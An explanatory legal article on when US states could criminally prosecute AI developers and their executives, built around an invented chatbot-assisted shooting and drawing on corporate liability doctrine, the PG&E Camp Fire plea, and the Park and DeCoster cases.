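# Criminal liability for AI developers under US state law, and its conflict with federal AI policy

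## Crimes, civil penalties and the division of power between states and Washington

Criminal liability for AI developers is the idea that a company that trains an AI model, or one of its executives, can be guilty of a crime when a failure to make the model safe leads to serious harm. In the United States, the idea comes mostly from the states. Officials in Florida and Tennessee, in particular, have looked for ways to prosecute developers under existing or new criminal statutes. Meanwhile, members of Congress and the White House have tried to override many state AI laws. The subject therefore involves both criminal law and the constitutional law that divides power between the states and the federal government.

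### An invented case

Suppose a company, the developer, trains a large language model (the kind of system that runs a chatbot) and decides how to release it. A second company pays for access to the model and builds a study app for college students on top of it. This company is a deployer, a business that builds on or offers someone else's model. Over several evenings, a 20-year-old man, the user, asks the app's chatbot for help with an attack on a bus station. He asks which gun to bring and when the hall is most crowded, and the chatbot answers him. He then shoots three victims at the station, killing two and wounding the third.

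The user is guilty of murder, and the chatbot's advice gives him no defense. Whether the two companies are also guilty is harder to decide. Nobody at either company wanted the attack or read the conversation before the attack happened. But suppose also that the developer's testers had seen the model give similar answers in the weeks before release, one of them wrote a memo about it, and the managers released the model on schedule anyway. Whether anyone besides the user committed a crime may then depend on who read the memo, how specific its warning was and what a fix would have cost.

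The chatbot itself could be a defendant only in theory. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has proposed a model under which an AI program could be directly guilty of some offenses. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit, but Kingston also raises the problem of who or what a court would punish. American prosecutors and legislators have targeted companies and people instead.

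### Private lawsuits, civil penalties and prosecutions

The bus-station attack could bring the developer into court in several ways. The simplest is a private lawsuit, in which the wounded victim and the families of the dead sue the company for damages. Such suits over software usually allege negligence, and the plaintiffs must show that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Kingston thinks causation is much harder to prove when a program only recommends an action than when it takes one, because a person has to act in between. The bus-station case fits that description. The plaintiffs need not prove that anyone at the company had a guilty mind, however, because negligence concerns conduct.

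A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a statute, such as one that requires it to publish a safety plan or report accidents. The state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, typically asks a court to order payment. Some of these statutes take fault into account. Adam's Law, a California statute on chatbots and children that takes effect in July 2027, sets a penalty of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, according to the *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, which the law firm Orrick updates monthly. But a civil penalty of any size carries no prison sentence or criminal conviction.

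Only the government can begin a criminal prosecution, as the U.S. Courts explain in *Criminal Cases*, the federal judiciary's guide for the public. The families can urge a prosecutor to act, but they cannot file charges themselves.

The prosecutor must then usually prove a mental state, or *mens rea*, as well as an act. The most serious crimes tend to require intention or knowledge. Recklessness, the next level down, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act. Criminal negligence is lower still and means failing to notice such a risk, when that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. A few offenses, such as speeding, impose strict liability, so the prosecutor need not prove any fault. An executive who read the testers' memo and released the model anyway might have been reckless. One who never opened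 it might have been criminally negligent, or only careless in the ordinary way, which is grounds for a lawsuit but usually not for a criminal charge.

A criminal case also requires stronger proof than a civil one, for reasons the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about involuntary commitment to a mental hospital. In an ordinary dispute over money, the plaintiff needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not, and the two sides share the risk of a wrong verdict about equally. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, because "our society imposes almost the entire risk of error upon itself." Some places apply an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, to civil suits that allege fraud or other conduct close to crime. The justices admitted that they had no directly relevant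 studies of how jurors understand the three standards, but supposed that jurors best understand the difference between the lowest and the highest. Evidence showing only that the executive had probably read the memo could be enough for a civil penalty but not for a conviction that depended on her having read it.

If the jury convicts a person, the judge can impose prison, a fine paid to the government, restitution paid to the victims, and a period of supervision. The conviction also leaves a criminal record. If the jury acquits, the government cannot appeal or try the person again for the same offense. Most defendants never face a jury. According to the U.S. Courts, more than 90 percent of federal defendants plead guilty.

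Whether a sanction is criminal depends mostly on what the legislature intended, not on how severe the sanction is. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Hudson v. United States* (1997). A federal bank regulator had concluded that John Hudson, who chaired two small Oklahoma banks, and two colleagues had arranged loans to other people that were really for Hudson. The three men settled, agreeing to pay between $12,500 and $16,500 each and to stay out of banking unless the regulators consented. Almost three years later federal prosecutors indicted them over the same loans, and the men objected that the Constitution forbids punishing anyone twice for one offense. The Court let the prosecution go ahead because Congress had meant the earlier sanctions to be civil, and judges will override that choice only on "the clearest proof" that a sanction is criminal in substance.

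A legislature can therefore include large civil penalties in a safety law, and even bar people from an industry, without giving the accused the protections of a criminal trial. A civil penalty does not prevent a later prosecution, so after the bus-station attack a state could collect a penalty from the developer and then prosecute it for the same release.

### What a conviction means for a company

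A court cannot jail a company, but it can impose most other consequences of a conviction. According to *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service overview of federal law, a judge can fine the company, order it to pay restitution, confiscate its property, bar it from certain kinds of business, or put it on probation with conditions. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend that a company run for criminal purposes be fined enough to strip it of all its assets, if the statutory maximum allows. The officers and employees who committed the crime can also be charged and sent to prison.

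Corporations also lack a person's Fifth Amendment right to refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, so the developer in the bus-station case could not withhold the testers' memo on that ground. Few of these cases reach a jury. More often the company pleads guilty or signs a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the prosecutor pauses the case while the company does what it promised.

State penalties can be much weaker than the federal list suggests. In June 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, a wildfire in Butte County. Fortune (2020) reported that California law capped a corporation's fine at $10,000 per death, or $840,000 for all 84. A further $50,000 for the unlawful fire, state fees and the cost of the prosecution brought the total to about $4 million. The judge, Michael Deems, said a person convicted of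 the same crimes would probably have received about 90 years in prison.

A fine that small would barely affect a large AI company's finances. Where fines are this low, a state's criminal law has to deter developers through the stigma of conviction, exclusion from some lines of business, and the chance that an executive goes to prison.

### Who writes criminal law

Each state has a general authority, called the police power, to make laws for the safety and welfare of its people. Congress may legislate only on the subjects that the Constitution assigns to it, such as commerce among the states. The Constitution mentions only a handful of crimes, including treason, counterfeiting and piracy. Murder, assault and most fraud are crimes because state legislatures made them so.

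Congress has used its listed powers very broadly. Blondel's *The Structure of Criminal Federalism*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, finds that the federal criminal code overlaps almost entirely with state criminal law. Yet the federal government prosecutes fewer than five percent of the country's felonies, and its share has been small for a century. Blondel attributes this to the states having to answer every emergency call and deal with every case, while federal prosecutors choose where to step in. After Dylann Roof's massacre in South Carolina, for instance, local patrol officers arrested him and the state held him on murder charges while federal investigators built their own case. He was convicted in both systems.

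The same article gives reason to doubt that county prosecutors will take on AI companies. Many local prosecutors handle hundreds of cases a year, compared with about ten for a federal prosecutor, and they tend to neglect complicated technical crimes or settle them for lesser charges. A case about how a company trained and tested a language model would be among the most technical criminal cases.

The Supreme Court has generally protected the states' leading role in criminal law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a woman under a chemical weapons statute for spreading toxic chemicals to hurt a rival. The justices refused to read the statute so broadly, because Pennsylvania's own laws could deal with such an assault and Congress does not normally intrude on the states' power over local crime.

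Congress can override state law, including criminal law, when it acts within the powers listed in the Constitution. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", so conflicting state law must yield. Lawyers call this preemption, and Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication.

The U.S. Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Kansas v. Garcia* shows more clearly what it takes for federal law to displace a state crime. Kansas had convicted three men, none of them authorized to work in the United States, of using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms when they took jobs. The men argued that federal immigration law left such matters to federal authorities, and the Kansas Supreme Court overturned the convictions. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that "criminal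 law enforcement has been primarily a responsibility of the States", and that federal law does not preempt a state crime merely because a federal crime covers some of the same ground. Preemption has to rest on the Constitution, a treaty or a valid statute, not just on the enforcement priorities of federal officials.

The immigration statute in that case expressly bars most state penalties, civil or criminal, against employers who hire unauthorized workers, but it has no such clause for the workers. Four justices dissented in part because they thought the statute as a whole implied a similar bar for fraud about the right to work. Even a fairly detailed federal law can therefore leave judges divided over which crimes states can still enforce. For AI, the decision means that a president cannot cancel a state's criminal law by announcing a policy, though Congress might be able to do so by passing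 a statute.

### The position in December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on AI. The states have passed many narrower ones, and those that create crimes usually target people who make or spread fake images. Orrick lists an Alabama law that makes distributing deceptive AI-generated media to influence an election a misdemeanor the first time and a felony after that, and an Arizona law that makes disclosing realistic fake intimate images a misdemeanor. California attaches criminal penalties to its rules on how health insurers use AI to review treatment, so those penalties can apply to companies that deploy AI. Several states have also passed safety laws, enforced with civil penalties, for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. In April 2026 Florida opened the first state criminal investigation of an AI developer. The Florida Attorney General's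 Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), tied the investigation to a shooting at Florida State University, for which OpenAI denies responsibility (Fortune, 2026). Florida is also suing the company in a separate civil case, which Rohrer (2026) describes in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

No state has yet convicted a developer for what a user did with its model, so it is still an open question whether a failure like the one in the bus-station case should be a crime, given that the victims can already sue and the state can already seek civil penalties. It is also an open question whether the federal government can prevent a state from making it one.

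## When a company itself is guilty of a crime

A company acts only through people, so to convict a company, a court needs a rule for deciding whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. Lawyers call this corporate attribution. The rules differ by state, and in the bus-station case they could decide whether the developer is guilty even if nobody disputed the facts.

Suppose a release engineer at the developer read the testers' memo, which nobody senior to her had heard of, and shipped the model anyway to meet the deadline. Assume for now that she is guilty of manslaughter for doing so. Whether a court could convict her when the user fired the gun is a harder question, which depends on her state of mind and on causation.

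### The federal rule

Federal courts follow *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a doctrine borrowed from civil injury law. The U.S. Supreme Court approved its use in criminal cases in 1909, when it upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates to a customer in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. Under this doctrine, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of her job and at least partly to benefit the company. An employee acts within that scope if she has actual authority to do that kind of thing or if an outsider would reasonably believe she does (Androphy, *General Corporate Criminal Liability*, 1997). The engineer's job was to ship models, and meeting the deadline helped the developer's business, so the developer would be guilty too.

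A company can be criminally liable for an employee's conduct even if it specifically prohibited that conduct and the employee went to great lengths to conceal it (Luskin 2020, *Caring About Corporate "Due Care"*). A strong compliance program is no defense. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* (2021) makes the usual objection that one person's guilt is a poor proxy for an organization's responsibility. Under the current rule, a developer with careful safety procedures and one rogue engineer is as guilty as a developer with no procedures, although a prosecutor may well treat the two differently.

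### The Model Penal Code

Many states use a narrower rule from section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code. The Code is a set of draft criminal laws that the American Law Institute, a private group of legal experts, published in 1962 for legislatures to copy. For homicide and most other serious crimes, the company is guilty only if its board of directors or a "high managerial agent" committed, authorized or recklessly tolerated the crime. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with duties so important that her conduct can fairly be taken to represent company policy. The release engineer probably does not qualify, so the developer would not be guilty.

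The Code keeps the broader rule for minor offenses, and for crimes outside the main criminal code that the legislature plainly meant to apply to companies. In these cases, a company is guilty if any employee commits the crime while acting within her job. A company can also be guilty of failing to carry out a specific duty that the law places on companies. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Penal liability of corporations and unincorporated associations* follow this structure closely. A legislature that writes a new AI crime can therefore choose how senior the guilty employee has to be. If it makes clear that the crime applies to companies, prosecutors may not need to find a guilty executive.

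### Florida, California, New York and Tennessee

Florida's courts created its rule, which is close to the federal one. In *State v. Municipal Auto Sales, Inc.* (1969), two salesmen at a Miami car dealer had allegedly persuaded buyers of a $1,150 car to sign a blank contract, which came back with a price of $1,547. The state appeals court allowed the charges against the dealer. It held that a company must have "authorized or acquiesced in" the crime, but that knowingly taking the proceeds counts as acquiescing.

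Four years later, *West Valley Estates, Inc. v. State* (1973) appeared to weaken the requirement further. A vice president of a land company had told a contractor to dredge beyond the limits of a permit, without the president's or the board's knowledge. The court upheld the company's conviction because the company had put him in charge of that part of its business, whatever his title. The developer could be guilty in the same way because it gave the engineer authority over releases.

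A company charged with homicide in Florida might cite *State ex rel. Losey v. Willard*, a 1951 opinion in the state that described companies as generally immune from prosecution for crimes of personal violence, though it noted that at least one court had allowed an indictment for involuntary manslaughter. Courts elsewhere have since moved away from this view. In *Granite Construction Co. v. Superior Court* (1983), a California appeals court refused to exempt companies from manslaughter charges and treated them as answerable for their agents' acts on the same basis as individuals. Even so, *Corporate Criminal Liability for Homicide* (Harlow, 2011) calls the American framework for such cases ill fitting and largely ineffective, and proposes a separate statute.

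New York follows the Model Penal Code for most felonies. Under its statute, *Criminal liability of corporations* (New York State Senate, 2023), a company is liable for crimes that its board or a high managerial agent "recklessly tolerated". For misdemeanors, some environmental crimes and crimes in which a worker dies or suffers serious injury, any employee's guilt is enough to convict the company. A New York company can therefore be easier to convict over the death of an employee than over the death of a member of the public.

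Tennessee's statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 39. Criminal Offenses § 39-11-404* (2024), is narrower because the board or senior manager must have "knowingly" tolerated the crime. The state's model jury instruction, Tennessee Courts' *Corporate Liability*, defines knowledge as awareness. Under the statute, a company is also guilty if it intentionally fails to perform a duty that criminal law places on it. The instruction adds that the board or a senior manager must have authorized, commanded or knowingly tolerated the failure, which appears to go beyond the statute. As in the Model Penal Code, any employee's crime is enough to make the company guilty if the offense is a misdemeanor or the legislature meant it to cover companies.

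The difference between reckless and knowing toleration matters if a vice president suspected that engineers were ignoring safety memos and chose not to ask. The table shows the possible outcomes for the developer on an ordinary felony manslaughter charge if only the engineer knew anything, and if the vice president had that suspicion.

| Rule | Only the engineer knew of the memo | The vice president suspected and did not ask |
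|---|---|---|
| Federal rule | Guilty | Guilty |
| Florida | Probably guilty, if she had authority over releases | Probably guilty, for the same reason |
| California | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| New York | Not guilty, unless her authority was comparable to an officer's | Guilty, if not asking was reckless |
| Tennessee | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, because suspicion falls short of awareness |

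### Adding up what employees knew

All of these results assume that at least one employee committed the crime. In a large company, there may be no such employee. Perhaps a tester knew that the model gave advice on attacks, an analyst knew that troubled students were using the study app, and the engineer knew that a safety filter was off, but none of them knew what the others knew.

Under the theory of collective knowledge, which Androphy credits to the federal courts, a prosecutor can add together what different employees knew and attribute the total to the company. The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told jurors that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, and a federal appeals court approved the instruction. Without a rule like this, a company could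 protect itself by keeping information divided among its departments.

The theory is disputed because it can attribute to a company a guilty mind that no person had. It works best for crimes that require only knowledge of certain facts, such as the size of a withdrawal. It is harder to apply to recklessness, because three people who each know one harmless fact have not consciously disregarded a risk. It also fits poorly with the statutes in New York and Tennessee, which for most felonies require that a senior person took part in the crime or tolerated it.

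### When no employee wrote the words

A further problem is that no employee wrote or approved the chatbot's advice to the gunman. *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad* predicts that machine learning will make it even harder to trace a company's misconduct to a single offender. Legal scholars have suggested several ways to connect a model's output to the company.

The most conservative approach is to treat the model as a tool. The company's act is then the human decision to release the model, and the model's answers are consequences of that decision. This approach needs no new law, and it suits the case of the engineer who read the memo. It is of little help to prosecutors when nobody at the company foresaw what the model would do.

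*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers who would be guilty if AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, planned crimes and hired people online for the physical work. Writing mainly about English law, Krook assesses the user, the agent, the developer and the hired workers in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 answers, only one is a clear yes, for a user who sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what someone knew, intended or neglected, and nine are a no. The developer comes closest to guilt when it could foresee a criminal user and built no safeguards. A developer with good safeguards could argue that the user deliberately bypassed them. The tally depends on which scenarios Krook chose, so it doesn't measure how common such gaps in liability would be in practice.

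In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that a company should answer for an algorithm as it would for a human worker if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. Prosecutors could then use the existing rules on employees. But those rules pass an employee's guilt on to the company, and the law does not recognize an AI model as having a guilty mind. It is also unclear who employs the chatbot in the bus-station case, since the developer trained it, the deployer put it in the study app, and the user was giving it instructions.

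The comparison between AI systems and employees is also weak on supervision. Employers are held responsible partly because they can supervise their staff. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may fail with systems that make decisions nobody can interpret and work at enormous speed and scale.

Systems intentionality, an Australian idea, is a way to establish a company's state of mind without finding a guilty individual. Its main proponent, the legal scholar Elise Bant, reads that state of mind from the company's policies, practices and systems of conduct. Judges of Australia's High Court drew on similar reasoning in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil consumer case. In a passage that Krook quotes, they accepted that a company can be responsible for automated processes arising from a system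 built with the authority of its senior people. Australia's federal Criminal Code has a related concept, "corporate culture", which the Attorney-General's Department defines as including an attitude, policy, rule or practice within the company.

Krook applies the idea to AI developers. If a company releases an agent with poor safety standards and no proper testing process, he would infer that the company itself was reckless. In the bus-station case, a prosecutor could point to a release process in which nobody had to read the testers' warnings. But Krook concedes that both civil and criminal law would have to change first. A bad process also doesn't establish recklessness by itself, since it may show only that managers were careless, not that they were aware of the risk. And the developer could cite the same process in its defense, because it employed testers and they found the problem.

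### Pacific Gas and Electric and the Camp Fire

California convicted PG&E of homicide without finding a guilty employee when the company pleaded guilty over 84 deaths in the Camp Fire. On November 8, 2018, a worn metal hook that helped hold up a 115,000-volt line snapped on a PG&E tower in the Feather River Canyon. The resulting fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in less than an hour and a half. It destroyed about 18,800 structures, according to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020).

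The prosecutors' evidence was mostly about maintenance. The Utility Reform Network (2020), a consumer group, attached their report to its comments to state regulators. The hook was at least 97 years old. PG&E had bought the line in 1930 and had no record of who made the hook or what metal it was made of. In 1987 PG&E's laboratory had photographed grooves in similar hooks from another line. In 2010 a consultant, Quanta Technologies, recommended sampling the oldest towers and sending inspectors to climb them every three to five years, but PG&E adopted no new inspection policy for its oldest equipment. A senior director told investigators that the consultant's failure data were unreliable.

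Less than five months before the fire, a PG&E scientist calculated that some of the plates such hooks hung from would last 97 to 100 years. Nobody ordered a check of hooks and plates of that age. Over the years, the company had also made its inspections less frequent and less thorough. One division looked after the towers and another the lines, and each assumed the hooks were the other's job.

The prosecutors considered charging executives, but California law required proof of personal involvement or knowledge. District Attorney Michael Ramsey told the court that hundreds of employees could have noticed the wear over 50 years but none had documented it, Courthouse News reported. Committees had decided how to handle inspections. The prosecutors also thought it almost impossible to prove that someone making a decision in 1995 knew it risked a catastrophe more than 20 years later. They charged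 the company instead, reasoning that "the corporation as an entity is tasked with that knowledge".

This is effectively collective knowledge, and it combines what people knew across decades as well as departments. But PG&E pleaded guilty, so no trial court had to decide whether the theory was sound. The prosecutors could also rely on a state law requiring utilities to maintain their lines in a way that minimized the risk of catastrophic wildfire. A case against an AI developer would have to be based on a comparable duty or on the act of releasing the model.

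PG&E agreed to the plea in March 2020, and prosecutors promised not to bring further criminal charges, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported. Its chief executive, Bill Johnson, entered the plea in June while the judge read the names of the dead, according to KQED. The company also agreed to spend up to $15 million over five years on supplying water. Its civil settlements over this and other wildfires totaled $25.5 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *PG&E takes responsibility for 2018 California fire deaths*. That is more than 6,000 times the criminal penalty of about $4 million. Ramsey asked lawmakers for heavier punishments for companies, ABC10 reported.

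The judge had few other options. PG&E indicated that it would decline probation, which left only a fine, and the prosecutors expected its bankruptcy to wipe out any order to compensate the victims. PG&E was already on federal probation over a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, and one of the conditions was that it commit no more crimes. That conviction had not prevented the Camp Fire, but it gave a federal judge continuing power over the company. In August 2020, according to The Utility Reform Network, Judge William Alsup added probation requirements for inspecting power lines and keeping records of the condition of tower parts. The state court gained no such control from California's 84 manslaughter convictions. A state that wanted a judge to supervise how a convicted AI developer tests its models would need a sentencing law that did not let the company refuse probation.

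## When an executive is personally guilty

California prosecutors charged PG&E over the Camp Fire but none of its executives. Running a company does not by itself make an executive guilty of its crimes. A prosecutor can convict an executive by proving that she took part in the crime, or that she knew employees were breaking the law and let them continue. Under some safety statutes, it is enough that she had the power to prevent a violation and failed to use it, a rule known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

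### Taking part in the crime

If, in the bus-station case, the developer's chief executive read the testers' memo and ordered the release anyway, the state could charge her personally with manslaughter. It would have to prove recklessness and causation, as it would against anyone else.

Illinois prosecutors went further and charged the managers of a factory with murder. Film Recovery Systems extracted silver from used X-ray film by soaking it in open vats of cyanide solution. In February 1983 a worker named Stefan Golab collapsed at the plant and died of cyanide poisoning. Prosecutors alleged that the managers had failed to tell him he was working with cyanide, teach him how to handle it or give him the right safety equipment.

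In 1985 a judge convicted Film Recovery's president, its plant manager and a foreman of murder and sentenced each to 25 years. Under Illinois law, a defendant was guilty if he knew his acts created a strong probability of death or great bodily harm, even if he did not intend to kill. The judge also convicted the company and a sister company of involuntary manslaughter. These were probably the first murder convictions of corporate officers over a death at work, according to the Associated Press' *On-the-Job Murder Convictions Voided* (1990).

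An Illinois appeals court reversed all the convictions in 1990 and ordered a new trial because the verdicts were inconsistent. Murder required knowledge, while manslaughter and a lesser charge of reckless conduct required recklessness, and Illinois courts treated the two mental states as mutually exclusive. The prosecutors had based every charge on the same conduct by the same managers, whose state of mind was attributed to the companies. The reversal does not rule out convicting an executive of murder for running a dangerous business. But under that rule, if a prosecutor charged a developer's chief executive with murder and the company with manslaughter over a single release, an appeals court could reverse both convictions.

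### Knowingly allowing violations

Donald Blankenship, the chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, went to prison for conspiring to break mine safety rules. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had found 549 violations there in 2009 alone. Many involved poor ventilation or a buildup of combustible material, and both problems contributed to the explosion. *US v. Donald Blankenship* (2017), the Fourth Circuit appeals decision that upheld his conviction, describes how he received daily reports of the violations. He told the manager in charge of the mine that paying fines cost less than following the safety laws.

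Blankenship had also received a warning similar to the testers' memo. A senior safety official told him in writing that supervisors told miners to keep running coal until inspectors caught them. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Blankenship said in a conversation he recorded himself that the warning would be a terrible document to have to hand over in a lawsuit if there were a fatal accident.

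The jury convicted him of conspiring to willfully violate safety standards and acquitted him of the other charges, which included securities fraud. He received one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the maximum for the offense, a misdemeanor. He faced no homicide charge, and the prosecutors did not have to prove that any particular violation had caused the explosion.

The trial judge told the jurors that a supervisor acts willfully if he knows workers are omitting a required safety step and deliberately lets the omission continue. She said he also acts willfully if he recklessly disregards whether his decisions will cause a violation. Blankenship challenged that addition on appeal and lost. The case is still not a clear example of a conviction for recklessness alone, because the judge gave a separate instruction on conspiracy. The Department of Justice argued that, because of this instruction,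 the jury must have found that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

Blankenship later tried to overturn his conviction because the government had withheld documents that might have helped his defense. A federal court agreed that prosecutors had improperly suppressed the documents, but the conviction stood, according to Safety+Health's *Appeals court denies Don Blankenship’s attempt to overturn conviction for mine safety*.

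Prosecutors could charge Blankenship because the federal mine safety statute places duties on every mine "operator" and defines the term to include anyone who controls or supervises a mine. A vice president at the AI developer who let engineers skip a safety test could be charged on a similar basis only if a statute required the test, made skipping it a crime and applied to supervisors as well as companies.

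### Guilt without knowledge

Neither approach helps a prosecutor if the chief executive never heard of the memo. The responsible corporate officer doctrine might, because it does not require knowledge. It goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was the president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded, and shipping them was a misdemeanor under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. There was no evidence that Dotterweich knew about the shipments. The jury convicted him, though it could not agree whether the company was guilty.

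An appeals court reversed the conviction because it thought only the company could be guilty. The Supreme Court reinstated it by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, reasoned that customers cannot check drugs for themselves, so Congress had dropped the usual requirement that a defendant be aware of doing wrong. He added that a company can act only through people, and that the law has traditionally treated everyone responsible for a misdemeanor as equally guilty. He concluded that the crime covered everyone with "a responsible share" in the shipment. He declined to say which employees that included and left the question to "the good sense of prosecutors", judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that guilt is personal and that Congress had not mentioned corporate officers in the statute.

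In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court explained more fully what makes an officer responsible. John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found the same problem in Baltimore in late 1971, and it wrote to him again. Park consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who said that the Baltimore vice president was investigating and would correct the problem. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the Baltimore warehouse had improved, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food. Acme pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

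The justices upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that officers have a duty to look for violations and correct them, and above all to set up measures that prevent them. To convict an officer, the government must prove that a violation occurred, that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. It does not have to prove any other wrongful act, but a job title alone is not enough. If the officer offers some evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power.

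Park argued that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. Burger accepted that a jury might want more evidence than a company's bylaws before it blamed the president. But the 1970 letter had warned Park that his system was failing, and mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities. Burger added that a president might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean even if he could not control daily conditions in 874 stores.

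Justice Potter Stewart thought the majority had described a negligence standard, and he agreed with it. He dissented because the trial judge had told the jurors to convict Park if he was responsible for the situation, without explaining what "responsible" meant. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

### Sending officers to prison

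Dotterweich received fines and probation, and Park only fines. A court's power to imprison an officer who did not know of a violation is more controversial. The leading modern case concerns Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that about 56,000 people fell ill. The company's owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to misdemeanors as responsible corporate officers. They stated in their plea agreements that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

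The DeCosters argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids imprisoning people who have not personally done anything wrong. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), two of the three judges upheld the sentences. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the DeCosters were punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, rather than for what their employees did. The sentences were short, and a misdemeanor would not make them felons. Quoting *Park*, she added that the public can expect vigilance from people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect its health. In 1943, another federal appeals court had upheld a company president's three-month sentence, also for selling contaminated eggs.

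The DeCosters' conduct made this argument easier to accept. Tests of the hens and barns had been coming back positive since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Employees had bribed a government inspector, and the trial judge found that the DeCosters knew about it. He concluded that neither man was "a mere unaware corporate executive".

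The case therefore gives little support for jailing an officer who took reasonable care. Judge Raymond Gruender, who cast the deciding vote, upheld the sentences only because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. He agreed with the dissenting judge, Arlen Beam, that imprisoning people purely for their employees' violations would raise serious due-process concerns.

The Eighth Circuit judges cited decisions from courts in Georgia, Minnesota and Pennsylvania against prison for purely vicarious liability, meaning liability for someone else's acts. They also cited a 1999 ruling on a Jacksonville ordinance, in which the federal appeals court that covers Florida held that a prison sentence requires "some form of personal blameworthiness more than a 'responsible relation'". That ruling does not bind Florida's state courts, but it would matter if an executive challenged a Florida statute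 in federal court.

The argument that the penalties are short also limits the sentences a state can impose. Murphy relied on an earlier decision that a one-year maximum for a misdemeanor is "relatively small", and contrasted it with another appeals court's view that a two-year maximum for a felony is not. To imprison AI executives for several years, a state would probably have to require proof of a guilty mind, which would remove the doctrine's main advantage for prosecutors.

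### Why AI would need a new statute

The doctrine applies only where a legislature has imposed a duty to protect the public and made breaking it a crime. The food and drug statute did both, and did not require a guilty mind for the basic offense. Manslaughter is different because the prosecutor must prove the defendant's own recklessness. A chief executive with complete control over releases would not be guilty of manslaughter if she was unaware of any danger.

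A state that wanted to use the doctrine against AI executives would therefore have to write a statute first. The existing safety laws for frontier developers are not enough, because they carry civil penalties.

Some state courts have accepted for more than a century that a manager's power to prevent a violation can be enough for guilt, if the crime does not require awareness of wrongdoing. In *Park*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited a Colorado case from 1904 and a Washington case from 1912 for this rule. It also cited related cases from Indiana, Tennessee and California. The most recent of these dates from 1937, so they show where courts accepted the idea but not how each state would apply it now. Later decisions include two from 2001, in which the highest courts of Indiana and Connecticut used the doctrine to hold officers liable for pollution in civil cases. A legislature could avoid this uncertainty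 by stating in the new statute which officers it covers.

### An offense for AI executives

Such a statute might require a frontier developer to test whether each model helps users plan mass violence, and forbid it to release the model while a serious problem reported by its testers remains unfixed. A developer that broke either rule would be guilty of a misdemeanor. An individual would also be guilty if her position gave her the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and she failed to take reasonable care to do so. She would have a defense if she was powerless to stop the release. The maximum sentence would be one year.

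In the bus-station case, the developer broke the second rule by releasing the model after the testers' warning. The chief executive had the authority to delay the release, and the fact that she never read the memo would not be a defense. A jury would have to decide whether she took reasonable care. If the company had a procedure that normally stopped releases when testers raised serious warnings, she might be acquitted. If a regulator had already written to her about an earlier model released with the same problem, she would be in much the same position as Park.

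Suppose the head of safety read the memo and asked for a delay, but the chief executive overruled him. She would then have known about the danger, so the state could also consider charging her with manslaughter. The head of safety would have a good defense if he could only give advice. But if the company's rules let him veto a release and he gave in to pressure, he could be guilty. Heads of safety might therefore prefer not to have a veto, which is the opposite of what a safety law should encourage. The legislature could address this by requiring every developer to give someone a veto over releases.

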